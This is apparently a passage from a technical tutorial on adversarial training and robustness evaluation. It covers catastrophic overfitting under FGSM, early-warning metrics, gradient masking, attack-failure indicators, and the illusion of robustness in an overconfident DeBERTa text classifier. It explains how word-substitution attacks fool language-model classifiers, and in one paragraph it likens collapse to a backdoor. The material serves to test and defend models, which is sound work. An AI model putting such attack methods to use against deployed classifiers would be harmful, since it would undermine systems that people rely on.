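Lin and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a slightly distorted loss surface produces a few abnormal examples, and training on these distorts the surface further, which produces more of them. They trained with single-step attacks from a random start and a budget of 16/255, twice the usual one. A few abnormal examples existed well before the collapse. Their number was 19 times higher when the collapse began in epoch 9, and about 66 times higher in epoch 10. Within epoch 9, robust accuracy fell from its peak to nearly zero in 18 weight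 updates, while the number of abnormal examples rose from 0 to 70.

When Lin and colleagues removed the abnormal examples from training, the collapse came later but still happened. This result is more useful than the correlation, which doesn't establish cause. Training on abnormal examples seems to speed up the collapse, but the distortion can develop without them, so filtering them out doesn't address the underlying cause. Lin and colleagues instead add a penalty that grows with the number of abnormal examples and with how much the attack changes the network's outputs on them. They report that this prevents the collapse in their tests.

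Andriushchenko and Flammarion found direct evidence of a cause in a very small network, which had a single layer of four filters. They trained it using FGSM with a budget of 10/255, and it collapsed in the same way as the large ones. One filter had turned into an edge detector that strongly amplifies pixel noise. When they set that filter to zero, the input gradients became largely consistent again, and their measure of alignment (explained below) rose from 0.08 to 0.71. They couldn't identify particular filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

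Label leaking can also misdirect training. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its step, so the network can learn to infer the label from the step. This would explain how FGSM accuracy can exceed clean accuracy. A simple test is to repeat the attack with the network's prediction in place of the correct label. If FGSM accuracy no longer exceeds clean accuracy, the advantage came from the label.

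Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, propose something close to label leaking. They compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network give a chosen answer, and argue that FGSM's changes come to contain a pattern for each class. One of their networks, trained with a budget of 16/255, finished with 76.6% accuracy against FGSM and 0% against PGD. Their collapsed networks were at least as accurate on attacked training images as on clean ones. Their evidence for class patterns is less clear, because the distributions of attack directions for different classes were distinct in a healthy network but overlapped completely after the collapse. One would not expect this overlap if the directions revealed the class. They attribute it to a separate pathway in the network that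 processes the attack.

Pan's measurements cast doubt on the idea that the objective rewards distortion. Pan took a running average of the network's recent weights, which was still robust, and moved in a straight line from that average to the current weights. Along lines that ended at collapsed weights, robustness fell by 69% to 77%, while the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting level and ended no lower. On this account, the objective does not reward the collapse, but the weights drift into it because nothing pushes them back.

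The flat loss along Pan's straight line is hard to reconcile with the doubling of FGSM accuracy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion observed, which should normally bring a large fall in the FGSM loss. Training also didn't follow that line, so the flat loss doesn't rule out a push along the actual path. Pan also describes the drift in plain FGSM training as biased, which means something does push the weights in a consistent direction. Measuring the inner product h·g_def from the first section during the batches before the collapse would help settle the question. A clearly negative value would mean the defence is misdirected, and a value near zero would support Pan's account. In both cases, giving the FGSM term more weight would not restore the missing protection.

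### Comparing the warning signs

The most direct sign is accuracy against PGD on a small batch. FGSM training needs two forward-and-backward passes per batch, one for the attack and one for the weight update, so 100 batches take 200 passes. Running a ten-step PGD attack on one batch of the same size every 100 batches adds ten passes, or 5% more compute, and checking less often adds less. With 128 images and an accuracy of 45%, the standard error is about 4.4 points, so a drop to 11% could not be noise, though a drop to 40% could.

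The PGD attack needs enough steps. In Pan's collapsed network, accuracy against three steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while ten-step PGD defeated the network, so testing with only the weaker three-step attack would have shown an improvement.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion instead measure whether the input gradient stays the same within the box. Their gradient alignment is

average of cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) )

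where η is a random point in the box and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It equals 1 if the loss is linear within the box, in which case FGSM finds the worst input exactly. It is near 0 if the gradients are perpendicular, as (3, 4) and (4, −3) are. In their FGSM run it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within the epoch of the collapse. As a monitor it needs one extra gradient for each image checked. They also use it as a penalty during training, which prevents the collapse but makes FGSM training about three times slower.

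PertAlign, the measure that Teymourian and colleagues propose, replaces the random point with the attacked input:

PertAlign = cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η + δ, y) )

The attack step computes the first gradient and the weight update can supply the second, so PertAlign is nearly free. For a small step a, they show that

1 − PertAlign ≈ a²k²/2

where k is the rate at which the gradient gains a sideways component, as a multiple of its own length. With k = 10 and a step of 8/255, the sideways component is 31% of the gradient's length and PertAlign is about 0.95.

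In one FGSM run on CIFAR-10, PertAlign began to fall around batch 3775, about 50 batches before accuracies against FGSM and PGD visibly diverged (around batch 3825). Teymourian and colleagues report in their appendix that gradient alignment began to fall at the same batch as PertAlign, although they say that PertAlign gives earlier warning than other measures. PertAlign's advantage is that it takes less computation. The count of abnormal examples rose only after the accuracies had diverged, as the argument about slopes would suggest.

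Pan got an earlier warning from a measure that takes more compute, the cosine between the direction of the training attack and that of a PGD attack. In runs with three random seeds, the cosine declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell.

| Warning sign | Extra cost of a reading | Lead before the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| PGD accuracy on a small batch | Ten passes for ten-step PGD | None |
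| Gradient alignment | One pass | About 50 batches |
| PertAlign | Almost none | About 50 batches |
| Cosine of training attack and PGD | Ten passes for ten-step PGD | 200 to 300 batches |
| Count of abnormal examples | Almost none | None, reacts late |

The lead times come from a few runs, and the experiments define the start of the collapse differently, which may partly explain the difference between 50 and 200 batches. But all the leads are shorter than an epoch. Pan tried a range of statistics once per epoch and found none that gave a consistent warning. A practical approach is to record PertAlign at every batch, which takes almost no extra compute, and to run PGD when PertAlign drops sharply.

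The warning sign is a sharp drop in gradient alignment compared with the network's own recent values. Alignment can also decline gradually over the epochs without a collapse, as it did in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's ImageNet runs with budgets of 2/255 and 4/255.

### What each sign misses

The sign check detects overshoot, which is a late stage of the collapse. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli followed an FGSM-trained network batch by batch. It was robust for about 140 batches. Over the next 250, its accuracy against PGD fell to zero, while FGSM steps of 20%, 60% and 100% of full length became about equally harmless. The length of the step hardly mattered because its direction was useless. The 20% step became the most damaging one only after that, as in the example of overshoot. A developer who waits for the loss to fall on many examples may therefore find that robustness is already gone.

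Some collapses involve no overshoot. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also trained with one step of DeepFool, an attack that sets the length of its step for each image to just cross the model's decision boundary. Accuracy against PGD fell to zero between about epoch 36 and epoch 65. Longer steps remained more damaging than shorter ones throughout, but DeepFool's steps became too short to matter. Such an attack can raise the loss slightly on every example and pass the sign check while achieving almost nothing. Recording the average length of the attack and the average rise in loss alongside the count helps detect this.

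A network that always gives the same answer also passes, because no attack can change its loss. Teymourian and colleagues tried ten settings of Lin and colleagues' penalty on PathMNIST, and six produced networks that always predict the most common class, with 18.64% accuracy both on clean images and under PGD. A low count is therefore informative only if clean accuracy is well above the share of the most common class.

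High gradient alignment means that a single step is a good guide to the worst input, not that the network is robust. A linear classifier has an alignment of exactly 1, and FGSM may still fool it on every image. Gradient alignment also uses random directions, but the loss usually curves most in the directions attacks take.

PertAlign is measured along the attack direction, but it depends only on the angle between the gradients. If the loss curves only along the gradient, as in a − 50a², the cosine stays at 1 until the step passes the peak, then flips to −1. The slope ratio r from the best-step formula changes gradually in this case and uses the same two gradients, so it makes sense to record r alongside PertAlign.

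PGD accuracy on a small batch measures the collapse itself, but it can't warn of it in advance. Pan reports that choosing images the network only just classifies correctly did not give an earlier alarm, even though such images lost their robustness first. Of the initially robust images, 16% failed at least 100 batches before the median one. The measurement is also only as reliable as the PGD attack, which gradient masking can defeat too.

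### Shortening the step or going back

Once the network has collapsed it rarely recovers by itself, so a developer needs earlier weights to return to. In Pan's FGSM run, the running average of the weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy against PGD throughout the collapse. Before testing such an average, the developer has to recompute the statistics of the batch normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal values. Without this step, Pan's effect disappeared. Resetting the network to this average stopped the collapse in every run where Pan also added loss terms that tie clean and attacked outputs together. The reset failed with plain FGSM training, which suggests that going back is not enough if the same attack then resumes.

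Teymourian and colleagues change the attack. Their training method, SORA, keeps a moving average v of the slope ratio r and sets an upper limit on the next step:

limit = min( 2ε, 0.02 / (1 − v) )

It then draws a separate step size for each colour value of each pixel, uniformly between zero and the limit, so the average step is half the limit. At a budget of 8/255, the limit starts to shrink when v drops below about 0.68, which happens when the slope at the end of the attack is less than about 68% of the slope at the start. If v reaches zero, the limit is 0.02, or about 5/255. The calculation uses gradients from earlier batches, so it needs no extra passes.

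The table compares SORA with three other single-step methods at a budget of 8/255. N-FGSM starts from a larger random offset and doesn't clip the result back into the box. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Method | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet subset, clean | ImageNet subset, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.5 | 0.4 | 16.0 | 0.0 |
| N-FGSM | 74.9 | 1.9 | 49.4 | 15.5 |
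| Penalty on abnormal examples | 81.4 | 1.9 | 48.3 | 17.2 |
| SORA | 84.9 | 35.5 | 57.3 | 18.6 |

The PathMNIST result is striking, but the comparison somewhat favours SORA because Teymourian and colleagues used PathMNIST to choose two of SORA's settings, while the other methods ran with settings their inventors had recommended, mostly for CIFAR. When they halved N-FGSM's step, its accuracy on PathMNIST against ten-step PGD rose from 18.8% to 37.1%, compared with 45.6% for SORA. SORA is also sensitive to its settings on this dataset. Replacing the constant 0.02 with 0.05 cut its accuracy against PGD to 19.9%.

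On CIFAR-10, SORA and N-FGSM score 48.6% and 48.7% against PGD. SORA's limit stayed at its maximum for nearly the whole run, so there was little overshoot to correct.

Removing the adaptive limit from SORA cut its accuracy against PGD on PathMNIST from 45.6% to 17.2%, while removing the random step sizes cut it only to 45.4%. Teymourian and colleagues also claim that fixed step sizes cause the collapse because they lack variety, but these results support the overshoot explanation more. An experiment by Andriushchenko and Flammarion supports the same conclusion. They forced every change made by ten-step PGD to the corners of the box, where each pixel moves by the full budget, and the trained networks were as robust as with ordinary PGD (50.6% and 50.5%).

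### How a weak but sound attack differs

An attack can also be too weak without being misdirected. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that FGSM steps of 5/255 or less avoided the collapse when the test budget was 8/255, but left the network less robust than it could have been, because training never covered the outer part of the box. Such an attack raises the loss on nearly every example. The gradients before and after it remain aligned, and robust accuracy is disappointing but doesn't suddenly collapse. Mianjy and Arora's experiments with a weak form of PGD showed that training on a weak attack still helps.

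A collapsed network differs in that its FGSM accuracy rises as its PGD accuracy falls, or as the step gets longer. A gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy is not enough to tell the two conditions apart. In the sweep above, even the PGD-trained network scored 31.5% against FGSM and 17.0% against PGD at a budget of 17/255, about twice its training budget.

The most direct test is to compute the loss at a slightly shorter and a slightly longer step in the same direction, which takes two forward passes. The attack is too weak if the longer step gives a higher loss on most examples, and it is overshooting if the shorter step does. The test fails when the direction is useless, as in the middle stage that Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli observed. All step lengths then give about the same loss, and the problem is visible only in a comparison with PGD.

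The defence signal can be both weak and misdirected in the same training run. With a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion stopped FGSM training before the collapse and measured 36.4% accuracy against PGD. Shortening the step to 7/255 raised this to 45.4%, and ten-step PGD training reached 50.5%. Most of the gap between FGSM and PGD training therefore came from a step that was too long. Closing the remaining five points requires a better search within the box, because a longer single step would overshoot again.

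## Checking that the robustness measurement can be trusted

A robustness score counts the inputs on which an attack fails. The attack can fail because the model is robust or because the search for a fooling input went wrong. Let v be the share of inputs for which some change within the budget fools the model, and let f be the share of those that the attack finds. Then

true robust accuracy = 1 − v

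measured robust accuracy = 1 − v·f

Suppose that v = 0.90 and f = 0.95 before training, so the true accuracy is 10% and the measured accuracy is 14.5%. A misdirected defence then raises v to 0.95 but distorts the loss surface, which lowers f to 0.40. The measured accuracy rises to 62%, while the true accuracy falls to 5%. Giving the defence more weight might reduce f further and raise the measured accuracy again. A sound but weak defence would respond the same way, so the developer would conclude that this one was sound but too weak, and keep strengthening it.

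Since f can't exceed 1, the measured accuracy is never below the true accuracy if the attack stays within its budget. The best estimate is therefore the lowest accuracy measured with any such attack.

Some defences mask gradients by design. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) found that seven of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 depended on gradients that were missing, random, or too large or too small to be useful. The paper's attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. PGD adversarial training was one of the two exceptions, and kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. Nothing in it is designed to mask gradients, but a network can learn to mask them during training, as FGSM-trained networks do.

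### The standard tests and the reasons for them

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) includes them in a longer checklist. Most of the tests compare two attacks, one of which can do everything the other can. If the more capable attack succeeds less often, it is missing adversarial inputs it could have found.

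Iterative attacks should beat single-step ones, because an iterative attack could take the same single step and then improve on it. An iterative attack that does worse is probably stuck at a local maximum of the loss, or has a bug. Plotting the loss after each step for a few images helps to tell which. If the loss jumps up and down instead of mostly rising, shorter steps may help. A network that has suffered catastrophic overfitting still passes this comparison between attacks, because PGD, an iterative attack, still works on it.

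Attacks that use gradients should also beat attacks that don't, because an attacker who knows the weights can still run attacks that ignore them. Some gradient-free attacks estimate the slope from changes in the model's output probabilities. Hard-label attacks use only the model's final answer, which makes them slower but less affected by distortions in the loss surface. A transferred attack finds inputs that fool a similar model, often the undefended version, and tries them on the defended one. It never searches the defended model's loss surface, so distortions in that surface can't misdirect the search.

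Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks image by image, because averages can hide an attack's failures. Suppose a gradient attack fools the model on images 1 to 60 out of 100, and a transferred attack fools it on images 41 to 90. The gradient attack looks stronger, but it missed 30 images on which the other attack succeeded. The model's robust accuracy is therefore at most 10%, not the 40% measured with the gradient attack alone. Random search is a cruder version of the same comparison. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred images. If random changes fool the model where a gradient attack didn't, the gradient attack needs to be improved.

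Giving an attack more steps should never lower its success rate, provided that it keeps the best input it has found. If doubling the number of steps clearly raises the success rate, the search had not finished. On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255, attacks usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, but Carlini and colleagues mention a case that needed a million.

A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so it shouldn't lower the attack's success rate. The same reasoning exposed FGSM in the step-size sweep. With no limit, the success rate must reach 100%, because the attacker can replace the picture with one from another class. If 5% of images survive an unlimited attack, the search has failed on those images. It may also have failed on them at the normal budget, where they would count as robust. A score at one budget can't reveal this, so it is worth plotting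 accuracy over a range of budgets. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) also reports experiments in which evaluations at a single budget proved brittle.

### Six indicators of attack failure

A checklist only helps if people follow it, and Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) note in *Indicators of Attack Failure* that thirteen defences published after the checklist still had overestimated robustness. They propose six automatic measurements of the attack's search, each with a fix for the problem it detects.

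| Indicator | What it measures | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | Whether the input gradient is zero or impossible to compute | Use an approximate derivative for the faulty component |
| Unstable predictions | Average relative change in loss at 100 random points very close to the input; 10% or more counts as a failure | Average the loss over many random changes |
| Silent success | Whether the search found a fooling input but returned a later one that doesn't fool the model | Return the best input found |
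| Incomplete optimisation | Share of the total improvement in loss that came in the last ten steps; 1% or more counts as a failure | Take more steps or longer ones |
| Transfer failure | Whether an input fools the stand-in model used for the search but not the real one | Include every part of the defence in the attack's loss |
| Unconstrained attack failure | Whether the attack fails even without a budget | Change the attack's loss |

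If the loss at an image is 2.0 and the loss at nearby points differs from it by 0.3 on average, the relative change is 15%, so the gradient at that image predicts the nearby loss poorly. If the best loss improved by 4.0 over the whole search and 0.08 of that came in the last ten steps, those steps contributed 2% of the improvement, and the search stopped too early.

Silent success is purely a programming fault, in which an attack returns its last input even when an earlier one fooled the model. Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of the four most-used Python attack libraries. They advise checking for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions on about ten images before running the full attack, because either problem makes the full run useless.

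They tested the indicators on seven defences, using 100 images for each. Earlier work had shown that the original evaluations of six of them were wrong. They added the seventh, deep neural rejection, to show that the indicators can also find failures in classifiers that detect attacked inputs. The table gives accuracy in per cent under the original attack, under the better of two versions of APGD with different losses, and under the repaired attack.

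| Defence | Failures detected in the original attack | Original | APGD | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure | 95 | 0 | 1 |
| k-winners-take-all | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 67 | 28 | 9 |
| Random input transformations | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation | 32 | 12 | 0 |
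| Ensemble diversity | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| Turning a weakness into a strength | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 77 | 3 | 1 |
| JPEG compression | Unavailable gradients, transfer failure | 74 | 51 | 1 |
| Deep neural rejection | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 75 | 2 | 3 |

Some of the repairs were simple. The ensemble-diversity defence's accuracy under attack fell from 48% to 0% when the attack took 100 steps instead of 10. Defensive distillation trains a network until its output probabilities saturate, which leaves no usable gradient. APGD with cross-entropy measured 99% accuracy on this network, but APGD with a loss based on the logits (the scores before conversion to probabilities) measured 0%. An automatic attack is therefore not enough if its loss also lacks a usable gradient. Even the better version of APGD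 overestimated accuracy by at least 12 points on three of the defences.

None of the indicators reported a fault on an adversarially trained network, which kept 48% accuracy, so they don't report faults everywhere. But Pintor and colleagues chose six of the seven broken defences because the evaluations of those defences were known to be wrong, so we can't use the results to estimate how often the indicators would catch a new fault.

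Pintor and colleagues also ran APGD on six models that were thought to be robust. Even with an unlimited perturbation budget, the attack failed on at least two of ten images for every model, and they call all six evaluations unreliable. For one model with 59% measured accuracy, the unlimited attack failed on four of the ten images. If those ten images were typical, as many as 40 of the 59 points could come from images on which this attack can't succeed at any budget. A better attack might still fail on those images at 8/255, so the indicator shows only that the score is unverified.

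### The Ensemble Everything Everywhere defence

A more recent case shows how hard it can be to rule out masking. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defence that shows a network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from many of the network's layers. The defence had withstood strong standard attacks. When an attack pushed an image towards another class, the changes also looked to people like objects of that class. This seemed to rule out masking, because it suggested that the gradients carried real information.

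Fort and Lakshminarayanan also tested for masking by removing one step from the rule that combines the predictions. Robust accuracy didn't collapse, which they took as evidence against accidental masking. But the test only covers the step they removed, so the noise and the rest of the ensemble could still interfere with the attack.

*Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024) re-evaluated the defence and traced severe gradient masking to its randomness and its way of combining predictions. A plot of the loss around an image was full of spikes. The gradient there reflects the nearest spike rather than the overall slope, so small steps along it don't help the attack. The attack also passed a unit test only about 60% of the time. The test uses a case where a fooling input is known to exist, so a sound attack should pass nearly every time.

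Attacks adapted to the defence then reduced its accuracy at a budget of 8/255 from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. These figures come from the corrected version of February 2025. The first version had reported accuracy close to zero because of a bug, which Fort (2025) described in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The bug let some changes exceed the budget by a factor of up to 20, reaching about 0.63 of the pixel range, which is more than enough to turn any picture uniformly grey.

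An attack that exceeds its perturbation budget can make a sound defence look useless, and the developer may then abandon a signal that only needed to be stronger. The code should include an easy check for this fault, which computes the largest change to any pixel after every attack and stops the run if that change exceeds the budget.

Fort argues that the remaining robustness is not trivial, and that many of the successful changes within the budget also alter what people see in the picture. Fort has an interest in the defence, but the corrected figures support the claim that some robustness remained. These figures are upper limits, because a better attack could lower them. At least 51 of the 62 points of robustness reported on CIFAR-10, and 34 of the 48 on CIFAR-100, were therefore false.

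### Overconfident text classifiers

Masking doesn't require noise or an unusual architecture. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, produced it by changing one number in an ordinary text classifier. The classifier was DeBERTa, a language model that they had trained to label film reviews as positive or negative. A classifier turns its logits l into probabilities with the softmax function, which can include a temperature T:

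probability of class c = exp(l_c / T) / sum over all classes i of exp(l_i / T)

A temperature below 1 makes the model more confident, but the class with the largest logit stays the same, so the model's answer to each text doesn't change. Any text that fools the original model also fools the rescaled one, so true robustness can't have changed. Yet lowering the temperature raised accuracy under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with similar ones, from 17.8% to 54.4%.

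TextFooler first ranks the words in a review by how much each one affects the model's output probability. Suppose the correct class leads by 4 in the logits, and removing one word reduces the lead to 3 while removing another reduces it to 3.9. At T = 1, the probability of the correct class falls from 0.982 to 0.953 without the first word and to 0.980 without the second, so the attack can rank the first word higher. At T = 0.1, the leads become 40, 30 and 39. All three probabilities then round to exactly 1 in 32-bit floating point, so the ranking is arbitrary.

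Raina and colleagues measured this effect by ranking the words of each review in their dataset with the original model and again with the overconfident one. The average correlation between the two rankings was only 0.29 for TextFooler and 0.28 for PWWS, another word-replacement attack. A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings were identical.

Some training methods can unintentionally have the same effect as lowering the temperature. Gradient normalisation divides the weight gradient by its length, so updates don't shrink as the loss approaches zero. This is probably why the logits keep growing after the model has learned its task. With normalisation, average confidence on clean reviews rose from about 97% to 99.96%, while clean accuracy barely changed. Gradient clipping, which shortens only unusually long gradients, left confidence at about 97%.

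The remedy is to recalibrate the model before attacking it. The tester chooses the temperature that gives the best probabilities on ordinary validation data, searches for texts that fool the rescaled model, and then tries them on the original model. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after this step. The DeepWordBug attack changes individual characters, and DDi-AT is a form of adversarial training that normalises its gradients.

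| Model | TextFooler, before | TextFooler, after | PWWS, before | PWWS, after | DeepWordBug, before | DeepWordBug, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.8 | 17.8 | 20.4 | 20.5 | 20.1 | 20.1 |
| Same model, lower temperature | 54.4 | 17.8 | 59.3 | 20.5 | 65.6 | 21.6 |
| Ordinary training, normalised gradients | 47.2 | 18.8 | 53.0 | 21.4 | 59.1 | 21.1 |
| DDi-AT | 56.5 | 18.4 | 61.1 | 23.1 | 66.7 | 22.9 |
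| PGD training, normalised gradients | 58.0 | 17.7 | 64.5 | 25.2 | 67.0 | 25.7 |

DDi-AT seemed to gain 39 points against TextFooler, but only about half a point survived, which is well within the variation between runs. Against PWWS and DeepWordBug it kept a little under 3 points out of more than 40. PGD training with normalised gradients kept more, about 5 of its 44 points against PWWS and 6 of its 47 against DeepWordBug. (Without normalisation, PGD training reached similar accuracy and recalibration didn't lower it.)

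Masking can also hide a real improvement. Raina and colleagues varied the number of PGD steps that DDi-AT used to find each training attack.

| PGD steps in training | PWWS, before | PWWS, after | DeepWordBug, before | DeepWordBug, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61.1 | 23.1 | 66.7 | 22.9 |
| 5 | 55.5 | 31.1 | 61.7 | 32.9 |
| 7 | 40.1 | 31.2 | 44.5 | 30.9 |

The three-step attack was too weak, and increasing it to seven steps was the right repair. The change raised the recalibrated accuracy under PWWS by 8 points but lowered the raw accuracy by 21. A developer who saw only the raw scores would wrongly think that the stronger attack had made the model worse and that the signal was misdirected.

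### Which tests catch overconfidence

Transferred attacks would have given a partial warning here. When Raina and colleagues tested the DDi-AT model on texts that had fooled the ordinary model, its accuracy under DeepWordBug was 48.5%, compared with 66.7% when the attack searched the DDi-AT model directly. A transferred attack shouldn't lower accuracy more than a direct one, so this is a clear sign of masking. With TextFooler, however, the difference was only 4 points, and with a fourth attack, BAE, the direct version lowered accuracy more, as it would on a model without masking. The transferred attacks also greatly understated the damage, since accuracy under DeepWordBug fell to 22.9% after recalibration.

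Comparing gradient attacks with gradient-free ones may not help either. TextFooler and PWWS rely on changes in the output probabilities, so saturated probabilities make them unreliable, just as they do gradient attacks. Hard-label attacks avoid the problem because they use only the predicted label, which doesn't change with temperature.

Recalibration can fail too. Raina and colleagues also made the model extremely underconfident, with probabilities of about 50.00007% for its chosen class. Fitting the temperature on validation data didn't correct this, and accuracy under DeepWordBug stayed at about 32%. Choosing the temperature that made the attack most successful reduced accuracy to 22%. Platt scaling, another calibration method, made the illusion worse, raising the underconfident model's accuracy under TextFooler from 21% to 70%. Trying several temperatures and keeping the lowest accuracy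 is therefore safer.

Real robustness gains remain after recalibration. Raina and colleagues trained with a temperature of 200, so the network had to push its logits further apart to reach a low loss. Combined with normalised gradients, this raised recalibrated accuracy from 18.8% to 26.8% under TextFooler and from 21.1% to 35.2% under DeepWordBug, while clean accuracy fell by one point.

Label smoothing can mislead an attack in a related way. This common training technique replaces the target probability of 1 for the correct class with a lower value, such as 0.9. In a two-class problem, let z be the lead of the correct class in the logits and p its probability. The slopes of the two losses are

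ordinary loss: dL/dz = p − 1

smoothed loss: dL/dz = p − 0.9

An attack changes the input to raise the loss. Under the ordinary loss, the slope with respect to the correct class's lead is always negative, so the attack lowers that lead, as it should. Under the smoothed loss, the slope is zero when the correct class has probability p = 0.9, which is the value training aims for on every example, so the attack has no gradient to follow. At p = 0.95 the slope is +0.05, so the attack makes the model more confident in the right answer. A test attack that reuses the training code can have the same fault, and switching it to the ordinary loss fixes this. Smoothing may also make the network's output nearly constant around each training example, which changing the loss wouldn't fix. In that case, random starting points and transferred attacks are better checks.

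### What a passed test leaves open

Carlini and colleagues describe their checklist as "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expect some completely ineffective defences to pass every item, and they point out that Mądry and colleagues' PGD training, one of the strongest defences at the time, didn't meet all of them. Pintor and colleagues compare their indicators to software tests, which can find known kinds of bug but can't prove that a program has none.

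Agreement between attacks is weak evidence if the attacks share a weakness. Four attacks that all depend on the same saturated probabilities can agree closely and all be wrong. Small samples can also miss faults. If a fault affects 5% of images, a random sample of ten will include no affected images about 60% of the time.

A failed test doesn't show that the defence is misdirected. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-evaluates a series of published defences and makes clear that a flawed evaluation doesn't mean the underlying technique has no merit. For example, the raw score of the seven-step version of DDi-AT was inflated by about 9 points under PWWS, but the model was still about 11 points more robust than the ordinary one. After a failed test, the developer has to repair the attack and measure again. If h, the gradient of the robust loss, came from the faulty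 attack, the developer has to recompute it too.

Attacks can only give an upper limit on robustness. For some networks, a mathematical proof can give a lower limit by showing that no change within the budget alters the answer on a particular image. If a proof covers 30% of the test images and the best attack leaves 48% correctly classified, the true robust accuracy on that test set is between 30% and 48%.

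## Checking that the weight update lowers the robust loss

If the attack works and the robustness score is reliable, the remaining possible problem is the weight update. The update lowers the loss on the inputs the attack just found, but a different change to the same image may then fool the model more easily. Two tests can detect this. The inner-product test uses gradients to predict how an update will change the robust loss, and the re-attack test applies the update and measures the change in that loss.

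### Predicting the change from gradients

The inner-product test starts from one saved set of weights. The developer runs a normal training step on one batch and records the change in the weights, Δθ. On another batch, a held-out attacker finds attacked inputs, and h is the weight gradient of the loss on those inputs. Then

predicted change in robust loss = h·Δθ

A negative value means the update should make the model more robust. The developer restores the weights and the optimiser's internal state, then repeats the measurement with new batches. Suppose 50 pairs of batches give a mean of −0.004 with a standard deviation of 0.010. The standard error is 0.010/√50 = 0.0014, so the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.0068 to −0.0012. The whole interval is below zero, which indicates that the update lowers the robust loss. With only ten pairs, the same mean and standard deviation would give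 an interval from about −0.011 to +0.003, which includes zero, so the result would be inconclusive. If training uses seven PGD steps and the held-out attack uses twenty, 50 pairs take about as much computation as 180 training batches, or less than half an epoch on CIFAR-10.

To judge the defence alone, the developer runs the training step twice from the same state, once with the defence term and once without it. The difference between the two weight changes is the defence's contribution. It should raise the robust loss only if the signal is misdirected.

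The two gradients need separate batches because noise shared between them would count as agreement. Suppose the true defence gradient and the true h are identical and have length 1, in a network with a million weights, and each batch adds random noise of length 10. With separate batches, the two noise vectors are nearly at right angles, so the inner product of the measured gradients is about 1, give or take 0.1. If both gradients had the same noise, the inner product of that noise with itself would add 100. Even two true gradients at right angles would then have a measured inner product of about 100 and seem to agree strongly.

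*Adaptive Sampling Strategies for Stochastic Optimization* (2017) proposes a related test for choosing batch sizes in ordinary training. This "inner product test" enlarges the batch until the sampled gradient points downhill sufficiently often. *On the equivalence of different adaptive batch size selection strategies* (2021) explains how the test splits the error in a sampled gradient into a part along the true gradient and a part at right angles to it. Only the part along the true gradient can turn a downhill step into an uphill one. In the example, the noise is ten times as long as the gradient, but typically only about 0.01 of it lies along the gradient. A batch can therefore be much too small to estimate the gradient well and still large enough to give a downhill step.

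*Constrained and Composite Optimization via Adaptive Sampling Methods* (2020) extends the test and explicitly treats the gradient and the step as independent, although they are not. That approximation may be good enough for choosing a batch size, but a diagnostic test can avoid it by using a second batch, which adds little computation.

### Why the cosine and the raw gradient can mislead

Many published comparisons of gradients use the cosine, which divides the inner product by the lengths of both vectors. *A Dynamic Sampling Adaptive-SGD Method for Machine Learning* (2019), for example, proposes an "acute-angle test" that compares normalised gradients. The cosine has the same sign as the inner product, so it shows whether the update raises or lowers the robust loss, but not by how much. If a defence gradient shrinks to a thousandth of its length, its effect on the robust loss shrinks by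 the same factor but the cosine stays the same, so a weak signal can still have a cosine of 1.

Noise also shrinks the measured cosine. In the example above, the two true gradients were identical, but their measured cosine would be only about 1/101, or 0.01. A defence can therefore be relevant to robustness even when the measured cosine is near zero. The test is whether the average inner product differs from zero by more than its standard error.

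The test uses Δθ instead of the raw gradient because the optimiser can turn a step that would lower the robust loss into one that raises it. Suppose the gradient of the robust loss is h = (1, 2) and the raw training gradient is (3, −1). Their inner product is 3 − 2 = +1, so plain gradient descent would lower the robust loss. But on its first step Adam moves every weight by about the learning rate s, whatever the size of its gradient. The change in the weights is then s(−1, +1), and h·Δθ = −s + 2s = +s, so the robust loss rises. Momentum, weight decay and gradient clipping can also change the update.

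*The best algorithm for adversarial training* argues that gradient descent has a hidden bias that affects how far apart a network keeps the classes under attack. Two optimisers could therefore both pass the test at every step and still produce networks that differ in robustness.

### Attacking again after the update

The inner product only approximates the change in robust loss locally, so the next step is to measure that change directly. The developer attacks a set of held-out images with the old weights and records the loss, then applies the update, attacks the same images again from scratch, and records the new loss. Both attacks should use the same number of steps and the same random starting points, without dropout. A single update may change the loss too little to measure, so the developer may need to repeat the comparison after 50 or 100 updates.

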